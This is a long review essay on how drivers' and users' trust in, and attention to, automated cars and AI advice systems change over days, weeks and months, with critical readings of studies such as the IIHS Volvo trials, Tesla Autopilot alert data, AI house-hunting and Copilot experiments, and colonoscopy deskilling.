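On Monday, the Nottingham drivers looked at the road for about a third of the automated stretch, or nearly seven minutes. By Friday, they looked for less than a fifth of it, or under four minutes. They had about 100 minutes of automated driving in total, slightly less than the Munich drivers. The obvious explanation for the different results is that the Munich drivers were required to watch the road and a monitor enforced this. The Nottingham car also drove on a simpler road, which may have made looking away feel safer.

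The decline in Nottingham was not complacency in the strict sense, because a Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, only to be able to take over when asked.

On Thursday, the car drove into thick fog, sounded an urgent alarm and gave drivers ten seconds to take over, compared with 60 seconds on other days. Drivers still watched the road much less on Friday than on Monday, although one might expect them to watch it more if events generally outweighed exposure. Everyone met the fog, so they might have watched even less without it. The fog was also only one event, and the car warned drivers about it.

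Trust did not fall after the fog either. It averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale on Monday and generally rose during the week, though the rise is uncertain. Ratings on the last three days were significantly higher than Tuesday's, but Large and colleagues report no significant difference from Monday's in their comparisons of individual days.

Drivers rated their trust only at the end of each journey. *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019), a fuller report of the same experiment, explains that the fog cleared after eight to ten minutes. Drivers could then turn the automation back on and go through an ordinary handover before they reached the questionnaire. Trust may have dropped in the fog and recovered by the end of the drive. In Kraus's experiments, one trouble-free manoeuvre was enough for trust to recover.

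Drivers had been handing over control about eight seconds after the automation became available, and they took no longer on Friday, the day after the fog. This suggests that they had not become wary of the car.

The event did affect answers to another questionnaire. People rated Friday's drive as significantly more demanding than those on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, although nothing unusual happened on Friday. Large and colleagues write that these ratings returned to their earlier level, but their own statistics show that this one had not. So people may have trusted the car no less than before but remembered that they could suddenly be needed. That is reasonable for a driver who has been told this can happen.

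### Less watching, better takeovers

Drivers in Nottingham watched the road less but got better at taking over. Burnett and colleagues compared routine handovers, which began with a message telling people to prepare to drive, on the first and last days.

| At the routine handover | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly or audibly startled | 26 of 49 | 6 of 49 |
| Eyes on the road when control passed to them | 22 of 49 | 39 of 49 |
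| Still using or packing away a device after the message | 14 of 49 | 17 of 49 |
| Average time until both hands were on the wheel | 16 s | 20 s |

Their steering also improved. On Monday, drivers drifted an average of more than two metres to the left of the lane's centre and were still outside their lane ten seconds after taking over, but on Friday they stayed within it. Some of this improvement probably came from practice with the simulator, since people had driven it by hand for only about five minutes before the car first took control.

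Burnett and colleagues interpret the drivers' slower return to the wheel as a sign of growing complacency and confidence. The drivers may also have learned to judge how long a minute lasts. Every routine handover that week had come with 60 seconds' notice, so they had little reason to take the wheel after 16 seconds. On Friday, four drivers took more than a minute to put both hands on the wheel, and three of them had a display that counted down the seconds.

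This is good calibration to a car that always gives a minute's notice, but it would be dangerous in one that sometimes gives none. In the fog, the car gave ten seconds' notice, and drivers held their lane better after that handover than after any other. The researchers suspect that the alarm made people more alert, which is plausible, but the fog also made drivers slow down. On Thursday, 21 per cent of them used the brake before the accelerator, compared with 6 per cent or fewer on the other days.

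Some drivers had a display showing the state of the car's sensors. It occasionally turned amber for about half a minute without anything happening. In the fog, these drivers had looked at the road and had at least one hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others. The amber warnings may have reminded them during the week that they might have to drive. But the display also turned red when the sensors failed in the fog, which alone might explain the difference.

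"Adaptation" can refer to several changes that move in different directions. A researcher who measured only gaze would conclude that people became worse prepared over the week, while one who measured only steering would conclude that they became better prepared. Large and colleagues warn that studying only the first or last day could have led to different conclusions.

### Trust between sessions

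Nkusi and colleagues asked drivers about their trust before and after each drive, so they could see how it changed between sessions. Drivers lost a little trust during these breaks, which averaged two to three days.

Studies that measure trust only after each drive, as the Nottingham experiment did, can't separate trust lost between drives from changes in trust during them. The change from one rating to the next is the gain during a drive minus the loss during the break before it. If trust fades between drives, such a study underestimates how much trust each drive adds and overestimates how much people have at the start of the next one.

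If drivers lose a little trust between drives, their trust could also level off before they have finished learning. Suppose a driver's trust starts at 4 on a seven-point scale. Each drive closes 40 per cent of the gap between her current trust and 6, and each break removes 10 per cent of whatever she has gained above 4. Her trust will settle at about 5.7 after each drive and 5.6 before the next. If she drives less often and each break removes half of the gain, it will settle at about 5.1 and 4.6. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people with the same car could level off at different points only because one uses it more often. Each person's trust would level off when she lost as much between drives as she gained during them.

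In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues studied a longer break, with a view to shared automated cars, which a person might use once a week or only when travelling. Twenty-five people supervised a partially automated car in a city simulator. After a tutorial, they made four drives of about seven minutes and rated their trust after each. They came back a week later and rated their trust again before driving. The car's performance varied between drives, and on the worst ones it braked abruptly at four of the ten junctions.

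Trust rose during the first session for 17 people, and 12 of them had lost some of it a week later. It fell for seven people, six of whom trusted the car more when they returned. The correlation between the change in trust during the session and the change over the week was −0.57. Hunter and colleagues concluded that people forget part of the trust or distrust they have gained and move back towards their initial level of trust.

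This correlation has a problem. Call the rating after the tutorial A, the one after the last drive B and the one a week later C. The researchers correlated B − A with C − B, so random error in B pushes the two changes in opposite directions. If someone rates the car too highly after the last drive, her trust will seem to have risen during the session and then fallen over the week.

We can work out how large this effect would be if nobody's trust ever changed. Suppose each rating has an independent random error with variance σ². Each change then has a variance of 2σ², and the covariance between them is −σ², so

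correlation = −σ² / √(2σ² × 2σ²) = −0.5

The observed value is −0.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.79 to −0.23. One would expect nearly the same result if people had forgotten nothing.

That is the extreme case. Each rating averaged the answers to 12 questions, which should remove some of the noise, and any real change during the first session would make the artefact smaller. I suspect that some of the drift was real, but the correlation can't show how much. Another possible explanation, between forgetting and noise, is that the latest drive influenced rating B and that this influence wore off within an hour. The order of the drives varied, so some people gave that rating just after a smooth drive and others just after a jerky one, although the researchers asked about trust based on all the drives so far.

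Random error does not shift a group's average, so the average loss of trust between sessions in Munich is better evidence of fading than Hunter's correlation. However, people may also rate a car more generously just after arriving safely.

Different parts of trust may last for different lengths of time. After the week away, 88 per cent of Hunter's participants felt equally or less familiar with the car, yet 80 per cent were equally or more confident in it. Sixty per cent rated it just as dependable as before. After a break, a driver may be less sure how a car behaves but just as willing to let it drive.

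Hunter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues (2019) in which people rated their trust after their last drive in a simulator, and again eight weeks later before riding in a real automated car. The two ratings did not differ significantly. The automation in that experiment worked perfectly, so trust may last longer when nothing has gone wrong. But the second rating was about a different vehicle, and people may have had other reasons for trusting a real car more or less than a simulated one.

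## Four weeks with partial automation on real roads

Drivers who use partial automation on a real motorway have to watch the road throughout and may be killed if they don't, whereas the Nottingham commuters were in a simulator that could not hurt them, and their car allowed them to look away. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars for four weeks and filmed them driving to see how people behave under real road conditions.

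*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten people who drove a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also steers but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, people used the car as they would their own and turned the automation on when they liked.

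### How the researchers coded the video

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten drivers and two further groups, describes the method most fully. Trained analysts watched footage from a camera above the driver and noted whenever the driver handled a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed, reached for something, or had both hands off the wheel. An action had to last at least half a second to count. The researchers left out footage too dark to read and kept only motorway driving above 25 mph. They then reduced the record to one observation per second, with a yes or no for each behaviour.

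They compared three modes (manual driving, cruise control and Pilot Assist) and two periods (the first fortnight and the second). Each comparison is an odds ratio. If a behaviour takes up a share p of the time in one condition and q in another, the odds ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The original ten drivers were eating, handling a phone or doing something similar for 5.7 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 18.8 per cent in the second. The share rose by a factor of 3.3 and the odds by a factor of 3.8. These two ratios are nearly the same for rarer behaviours. The researchers' estimate, 3.28, differs because their statistical model allowed for repeated observations of the same driver.

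These ratios describe seconds of driving, so "seventeen times as likely" does not mean that 17 times as many people took their hands off the wheel.

### Twelve times, then seventeen

IIHS first announced the results in November 2020, in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Lead researcher Ian Reagan said that after a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

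The two figures have different baselines, which are easy to mix up. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) reported that drivers were 12 times more likely to let go of the wheel than 30 days earlier.

IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage, but did not specify what kind in its correction. The researchers had all of the footage recoded and recalculated the results. They also dropped ten people who had driven a Range Rover Evoque with only adaptive cruise control, because their footage had not gone through the same checks. The corrected figures are higher. According to the notice, drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the beginning of the study, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

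The baseline for the 17 appears to be wrong. The later analysis gives these odds ratios for the same ten drivers having both hands off the wheel:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist against manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 3.78 | 1.40 to 10.2 |
| Pilot Assist against manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 17.4 | 3.44 to 87.9 |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 9.55 | 2.73 to 33.4 |
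| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 2.07 | 1.09 to 3.97 |

The figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the second fortnight. The increase from the first fortnight to the second was between nine and ten times. The ratios are consistent, since 3.78 × 9.55 / 2.07 is 17.4. The abstract of the 2021 paper also describes the hands-off result as relative to manual control. So the correction seems to repeat the press report's mistake with the figure of 12.

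The "more than three times" figure is harder to trace. The nearest match is the 3.28 above, which compares the second fortnight with the first. But that measure includes eating and grooming and leaves out hands off the wheel, whereas the measure in the 2021 paper covers electronics use and hands off the wheel. The 95 per cent interval for the 3.28 also runs from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes no change.

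### How much driving the figures rest on

The ten drivers contributed 35.6 hours of usable footage, but they drove manually for most of it. Together they used Pilot Assist for only 1.6 hours in the first fortnight and 1.0 hour in the second. While using it, they had their hands off the wheel for about half a minute in the first fortnight and less than four minutes, or 6.2 per cent of the time, in the second. At an average of 11 seconds each, that is about 20 episodes in the second fortnight.

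A few episodes by one or two people could therefore change the ratio greatly, which is why the intervals are so wide. For handling a phone with Pilot Assist, the estimated increase between fortnights was 6.57 times, with an interval from 0.04 to 1,065.

In the analysed footage, the average driver in this group used Pilot Assist for about 16 minutes over the whole four weeks, less than a single laboratory session. The true amount was probably larger, because the researchers excluded dark footage and other kinds of road. The drivers had reported spending at least an hour a day on highways, yet the data contain less than an hour a week for each of them. The published figures therefore don't show how much practice they had had by the third week.

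Some of the change may also have come from which drivers kept using the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave up on it. Suppose two drivers each use the system for an hour in the first fortnight, and one is distracted for 5 per cent of that time and the other for 25 per cent. The average is 15 per cent. If the careful driver then stops using it, the average rises to 25 per cent, although the remaining driver is no more distracted than before.

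### Two more groups

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025) adds ten drivers (group B) and nine more (group C) to the original ten (group A). All 29 drove the same two Volvos around Boston between late 2016 and spring 2019. In the table, "distracted" means doing any of the coded activities involving the hands and eyes, from texting to eating.

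| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist per driver, weeks 1–2 | 10 min | 14 min | 120 min |
| Pilot Assist per driver, weeks 3–4 | 6 min | 4 min | 53 min |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted when driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted when driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

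Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but ended up more distracted. Group A handled phones and let go of the wheel. Group B kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time and used electronics less in the second fortnight, but spent 24 per cent of its Pilot Assist time on things like eating and grooming, up from 1 per cent. This finding is based on only 36 minutes of driving by the whole group.

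Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist in both fortnights, roughly twice its share when driving manually.

When each fortnight is weighted by the hours driven, only group C was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it over the month as a whole. Group A was distracted for about 11 per cent of its time with the system and 14 per cent without, while the two shares were nearly equal in group B. IIHS therefore overgeneralises in its summary for the public, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), when it says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist.

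### Does disengagement take weeks?

The first trial had suggested that drivers pay attention at first and become distracted only after weeks of getting used to the automation. Group C is a counterexample if exposure is measured in weeks, but the groups' results may be consistent if it is measured in hours. An average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours in the first fortnight, over seven times as long as an average driver in group A did in the whole month. If distraction grows with use, drivers in group C could have become more distracted within the first few days, and a two-week average would have hidden the change. Analyzing the first fortnight trip by trip might show whether this happened.

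The published paper suggests a similar explanation, that people may relax sooner after spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well.

The groups differed in other ways too:

- For group C, the researchers changed the recruitment rule to at least 100 miles of highway driving a week. IIHS describes this as choosing people who drove a lot on highways, although the earlier rule of half an hour each way, five days a week, looks stricter on paper.
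- Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits during training. Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it first.
- A software update before group B started kept the steering active in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and sharp curves. Another, before group C started, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.

Any of these could have made group C more relaxed from the first day. Beggiato and Krems's simulator drivers also behaved differently depending on what they had read beforehand. The first update also matters because drivers in group A would have met more system limits than the others. Their caution in the first two weeks may have been a sensible response to steering that kept dropping out. The second update may explain why group C let go of the wheel for only about four seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds in group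 A by the end.

Even in group A, the change began before the third week. In the first fortnight, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were almost four times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. "Weeks" therefore seems to describe how long some light users took to become noticeably more distracted, and a new owner with a long motorway commute may not be careful for even a fortnight.

### Learning what an alert requires

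To counter this drift, a car can remind the driver to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how drivers respond to these reminders over a month. Fourteen drivers who were new to partial automation borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 and drove 12,161 miles with its Autopilot system on.

Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by detecting turning force on the wheel. If it detected none, it showed an icon, a message and a flashing blue light. After up to about 15 seconds, it added a sound. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Until then, the driver could end the alert by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

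| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first, silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent alert | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

Drivers ended alerts sooner and let fewer of them escalate. In the first week, 38 of 831 alerts went beyond the silent stage, and in the fourth week 9 of 1,113 did. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth.

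The alerts ended sooner, but drivers took just as long to put a hand back on the wheel, so the shorter alerts aren't good evidence that they became more responsive. Mueller and colleagues don't explain this difference. Drivers may have learned how little they had to do to end an alert. They ended 14 per cent of all alerts with the dial, and 3 per cent by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

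Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In the periods around the silent alerts, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display.

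The 26 per cent rise in silent alerts probably understates the change. Autopilot often issued alerts to people who were holding the wheel but not turning it. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of alerts in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. Applied to the rates in the table, these shares imply that alerts with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with a hand on the wheel fell from 210 to 142. This calculation is rough because hand positions were missing for almost a fifth of the alerts, but it suggests that hands-off alerts more than tripled.

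In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to a repeated event that has so far had no bad consequence. These drivers differed slightly because they kept responding and got better at it. They learned to satisfy the sensor with a nudge, which doesn't show that a driver has looked at the road. The gaze monitor in the Munich simulator would have been harder to satisfy without looking.

The alerts did prevent the longest lapses, which may be a substantial benefit, since a driver who has to respond every few minutes can't sleep through a journey. But Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the many shorter lapses outweighed this benefit. They coded behaviour only from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it, so they don't know how distracted drivers were during the rest of the trip.

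One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and ten of the 14 drivers never had one. Lockouts fell over the month mostly because that one driver learned to avoid them, so we can't infer much from the fall about drivers in general.

### One day a week without automation

In the Volvo trials, drivers chose when to turn the automation on. If they used it mainly on quiet stretches, where they would have picked up a phone anyway, a researcher comparing phone use with and without automation would mistake the effect of the road for an effect of the automation.

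Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. Thirty people in Utah with no experience of partial automation commuted in one of five car models for six to eight weeks. The researchers told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week, and compared that day with another from the same week with similar weather. The people coding the video taped over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that it could not influence their judgement.

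On days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they texted more with it on than with it off. But they did not text significantly more with it on than on days without automation. They used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. They probably texted less with it off because they turned it off when driving became demanding, and put their phones down for the same reason.

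This weakens the 17-fold figure, because people also chose when to drive the Volvos manually rather than with Pilot Assist. It is less of a problem for comparing one fortnight with the next, provided people used the system on the same sort of road in both.

Strayer and colleagues did find that drivers used their phones more with every week, and texted more. But both increases also occurred on days without automation, and at a rate that was not significantly different. (For all secondary tasks combined, one table lists the difference in rate as significant, with p = 0.03, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p of about 0.3.) Drivers may simply have been getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras. The results from Volvo group A give this some support, since the odds of handling a phone while driving manually also roughly quadrupled between the two fortnights.

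The control days don't completely rule out the automation as a cause, because a driver who gets into the habit of texting while the car steers may keep texting on the day she has to steer herself. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a second group who drove the same cars for eight weeks and never used the automation.

The cars' warnings became more frequent over the weeks, as the Teslas' had. Some drivers got more than one a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence with a little pressure on the wheel.

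The study also tested all the drivers under controlled conditions before and after the weeks of commuting. While they drove, a device on their forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Drivers respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention.

At first, people responded about 45 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on than off, which suggests that supervising it took more attention than driving manually. After six to eight weeks, the difference had fallen to 20 milliseconds on a straight motorway but had hardly changed on a winding mountain road (48 milliseconds before, 45 after). Recordings of brain activity showed no significant effect of automation or practice on either road.

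The researchers conclude that people came to pay less attention to the automation on the easier road. By this measure, though, they still gave the task at least as much attention as when they drove manually. The statistical model allowed drivers to differ in average response speed but not in how much the automation affected them, so the evidence for the change is probably weaker than the tiny p-values imply. A researcher also sat in the car throughout, which would discourage most people from reading their messages.

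Among the 20 drivers who completed all four questionnaires, trust rose from 3.25 to 3.75 on a five-point scale, with no sign of the early plateau that Beggiato's drivers showed with cruise control. They reported doing more things unrelated to driving while the automation was on, but also being more focused on the road.

### Few drivers, changing software and no staged failures

The three groups of Volvo drivers, the Tesla drivers and the Utah commuters total 73 people. Thousands of seconds of video per person don't make up for the small number of drivers, because seconds from the same driver resemble each other. In Volvo group C, one driver who liked to steer with a leg accounted for 87 per cent of the hands-off time with cruise control in the second fortnight. The volunteers were also unusual in some respects, as all 29 Volvo drivers had at least some college education and 12 of the 14 Tesla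 drivers were men. Larger trials are possible. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, recruited 120 drivers for its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* and lent each of them a car for four weeks.

Software can change during a study, and recruiting more drivers would not solve that problem. The Teslas ran 12 software versions while Mueller and colleagues were collecting data, and they did not examine what difference this made. The software in a single driver's car could change between her first week and her last. The oldest Volvo data were more than eight years old when the full results appeared in a journal, and Reagan and colleagues describe them as a benchmark for a less refined version of the technology.

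None of these studies staged an automation failure, because making a car steer wrongly on a public motorway would have been far too dangerous. The researchers also could not count on a failure happening naturally. The analysed driving includes about 32 hours with Pilot Assist, 124 hours with automation in Utah and, assuming an average speed of 60 mph, about 200 hours with Autopilot. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance of even one failure in all of that driving is only about 30 per cent.

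The trials record how people behave while the automation works, but they don't show how late people would notice if it stopped working. Reagan and colleagues cite a worrying 2023 laboratory experiment by Schwarz and others, in which drivers took up other activities and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for one. No one has measured whether drivers in their fourth week with a real car would do better than that because they know the car, or worse because it has never failed.

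## AI advice over days, weeks and months

Unlike the road trials, studies of AI advice can show how people respond to failures days or weeks after they start using a system, because researchers can safely give people bad advice about a choice such as which house to rent.

### Three sessions of house hunting

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had 201 people use a housing website in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches. In each search, participants saw 12 houses and earned a 25p bonus if they found the only one that met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent. They could search by hand or ask an advice system for a suggestion, which they could submit at once or check first by opening the house's details.

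The two suggestions in each session were either both right or both wrong. The eight groups, each of about 25 people, covered every possible order of right and wrong sessions. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after each session, and the website recorded how often they asked for advice and how often they submitted the suggestion. The table shows four of the groups, with the two searches in each session combined.

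| Advice in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Asked for advice | Submitted the suggestion, if they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 75%, 73%, 71% | 49%, 63%, 86% |
| Right, right, wrong | 64%, 80%, 74% | 53%, 58%, 11% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 65%, 81%, 56% | 59%, 31%, 14% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 48%, 48%, 31% | 9%, 13%, 13% |

People who always received correct advice asked for it about as often at the end as at the beginning, but became much more willing to accept it. People who always received wrong advice asked for it as often in the second session as in the first, but less often in the third.

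A good first session also made people less careful in the second. Of the wrong suggestions they saw in session two, people submitted 27 of 75 (36 per cent) if their first session had gone well, and 4 of 52 (8 per cent) if it had gone badly. People who got wrong suggestions in their very first session submitted 12 of 116 (10 per cent). So two correct suggestions seem to have changed people's checking more than two wrong ones did, and the change survived a two-day break. (These counts follow from the published rates. Most people contributed two searches, so the totals make the result look more certain than it is.)

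The effect did not clearly grow with more good advice. After two sessions of good advice, people submitted only 4 of 37 wrong suggestions in the third. But this group was small, and practice may have made the mistakes easier to spot, since participants overall found the right house in 92 per cent of searches in the third session, up from 66 per cent in the second.

Trust mostly followed the accuracy of the AI's advice in the latest session. It fell significantly whenever a session with wrong advice came after one with correct advice. When two sessions with correct advice came after one with wrong advice, trust rose after each.

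How often people asked for advice roughly followed their trust in the system after the previous session. In the group that got right advice in the first session and wrong advice in the next two, trust fell after the second session, and people then asked for advice in 56 per cent of searches instead of 81. Acceptance of advice could change before trust did, because a person could check a suggestion, see that it was wrong and reject it while still trusting the system.

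Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter a great deal. Part of their evidence is that average trust over the three sessions was higher when only the first session was right than when only the last one was. But this difference could arise even if first impressions had no special weight. Suppose trust starts at 4 and each session moves it halfway towards 6 if the advice is right, or halfway towards 2 if it is wrong. With only the first session right, the three ratings are 5, 3.5 and 2.75, an average of 3.75. With only the last session right, they are 3, 2.5 and 4.25, an average of 3.25. An early good session raises the average more because it also affects the later ratings, although trust ends much higher when the good session comes last.

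### Four sessions of delivery planning

The house hunters got six suggestions in total. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (Kahr, 2025), a dissertation at Eindhoven University of Technology, reports a somewhat longer experiment. People planned deliveries with AI advice in four sessions over two weeks, and the AI's performance changed during the experiment. Kahr also varied how she presented the AI and how uncertain the task was.

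Kahr measured trust by asking people and reliance by recording what they did with the advice. Across her experiments, the two were related but changed differently over time, so neither could serve as a measure of the other. People did not always adapt well when the AI's performance changed. Some early experiences anchored their behaviour, so for a while they relied on the AI too much or too little.

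People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI system. In a dissertation, Kahr describes this as a sign that trust can recover, but warns that the recovery may not always be appropriate. A familiar user is right to discount a mistake only if the system has not changed, and the same applies to a first failure after long error-free use.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) found another way that trust and reliance can diverge. For seven days within a two-week period, 51 gig drivers filled in daily surveys while using an AI tool that recommended work schedules. Their trust depended on how accurate they thought the tool's earnings estimates were, but hedged wording and more finely divided predictions made them more willing to rely on it even when they trusted it little. This willingness was self-reported, which is weaker evidence than a record of the hours they worked.

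### Early and late errors

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had already studied the timing of errors within one session. They had 208 people judge each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and also recovered.

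Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional mistake. That would help explain why familiar users were more forgiving in the longer studies. However, a significant fall in one condition and a non-significant fall in the other don't by themselves show that the two falls differed.

A smaller reaction to a late error can also be reasonable. Under the earlier formula for learning from error-free use, a first error should lower a person's estimate of reliability by about 13 percentage points after three good pieces of advice, but only about 7 after ten.

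The effect of error timing seems to depend on what people can do with the advice. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), another laboratory experiment, the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. People who can use part of a prediction may not need to reject the whole system after one bad result.

Trust and reliance may also influence each other from one decision to the next. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested this over repeated rounds of advice in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*. Earlier trust predicted later reliance, and earlier reliance predicted later trust. They found similar results when they repeated the study. This pattern fits a loop in which accepting advice that works raises trust, which leads people to accept more advice. But it could also appear if people who like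 machines score high on both measures throughout.

### Students and a programming assistant

In these experiments, the researchers controlled whether the advice was right or wrong. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) instead studied 71 computer science students using GitHub Copilot, a real product that writes and explains code.

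The students first attended an 80-minute lecture, in which the instructor explained how systems like Copilot generate text and demonstrated Copilot's features and some of its mistakes. They then had 13 minutes to understand and change a small piece of a program with Copilot's help. Afterwards, they spent ten days adding a feature to the same program, which had about 23,500 lines of code. After each stage, they said whether their trust in Copilot had changed during it.

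| Change in trust | After the lecture | After the ten-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Of the 71 students, 28 said that their trust rose during the ten days of project work and 26 said that it fell, so trust did not simply grow with use. Of the 35 whose trust had risen after the lecture, 17 reported a further rise during the project and 14 lost some of their trust.

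The students also answered six questions about trust on a five-point scale before the lecture and after each stage. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15, but neither change was significant. A researcher who plotted only that average might report that trust was growing slowly, when many students' trust was moving in opposite directions. The percentages measure how many students changed their minds but not by how much, so they don't show that students trusted Copilot less at the end than at the beginning.

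Among students whose trust in Copilot rose during the project, 57 per cent gave correct code as a reason. Among those whose trust fell, 54 per cent mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. One student gave Copilot the entire code base, but it could not find the file that controlled the right-click menu, so the student had to look for it.

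So trust depended on what happened during use, and more use brought more chances to see Copilot fail. A commuter using adaptive cruise control on a familiar road has the opposite experience. Programming errors are also usually easy to notice, because the menu item doesn't appear or the program crashes, whereas an unnoticed engine fault in Parasuraman's simulation went away.

However, the project was much harder than the lecture exercise, so this comparison can't separate the effect of longer use from the effect of harder tasks. Trust might have kept rising over ten days of small exercises. This fits Walker and colleagues' argument that experience should be measured by the variety of situations a person has met as well as by time. The study also ran in spring 2025, and coding assistants have improved greatly since then, so students today might find fewer errors.

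Shah and colleagues did not measure how carefully the students checked the code. A student whose trust fell may have become a better judge of when to check, or may just have been annoyed.

### Months and years of use

Over longer periods, people can come to use AI much more without becoming more confident that they can check its output. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent. On harder mathematical problems, people were more confident that ChatGPT's answer was right than that they could prove it.

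The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and people joined and left between them. Daily use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, but some of that rise may reflect who answered. The study also had no comparison group, and AI use was spreading generally at the time. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it provides little evidence of how any one person changed.

Interviews with experienced users cover much longer exposure. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and her co-authors interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts could readily name its flaws but had still come to trust it.

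Frequent changes intended to improve the system hindered this trust by making the system harder to understand and control. A laboratory system usually stays the same unless the experimenter is studying change. A worker who uses a real system for three years may have to relearn how it behaves several times, so she doesn't have three years of experience with the same system.

The experts also overrode some of the AI's correct decisions because they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. A plan can be correct by the system's measure and still be hard on the driver who carries it out. These overrides would appear as low reliance in a usage log, and a researcher might mistake them for distrust or poor calibration.

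The people interviewed were looking back over years, so their accounts can't show when these changes in trust happened or how often anyone checked a plan. Workers who disliked the system may also have left before the interviews.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Long-term use of an aid may also change how well people work without it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

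Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

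The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, with AI switched off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
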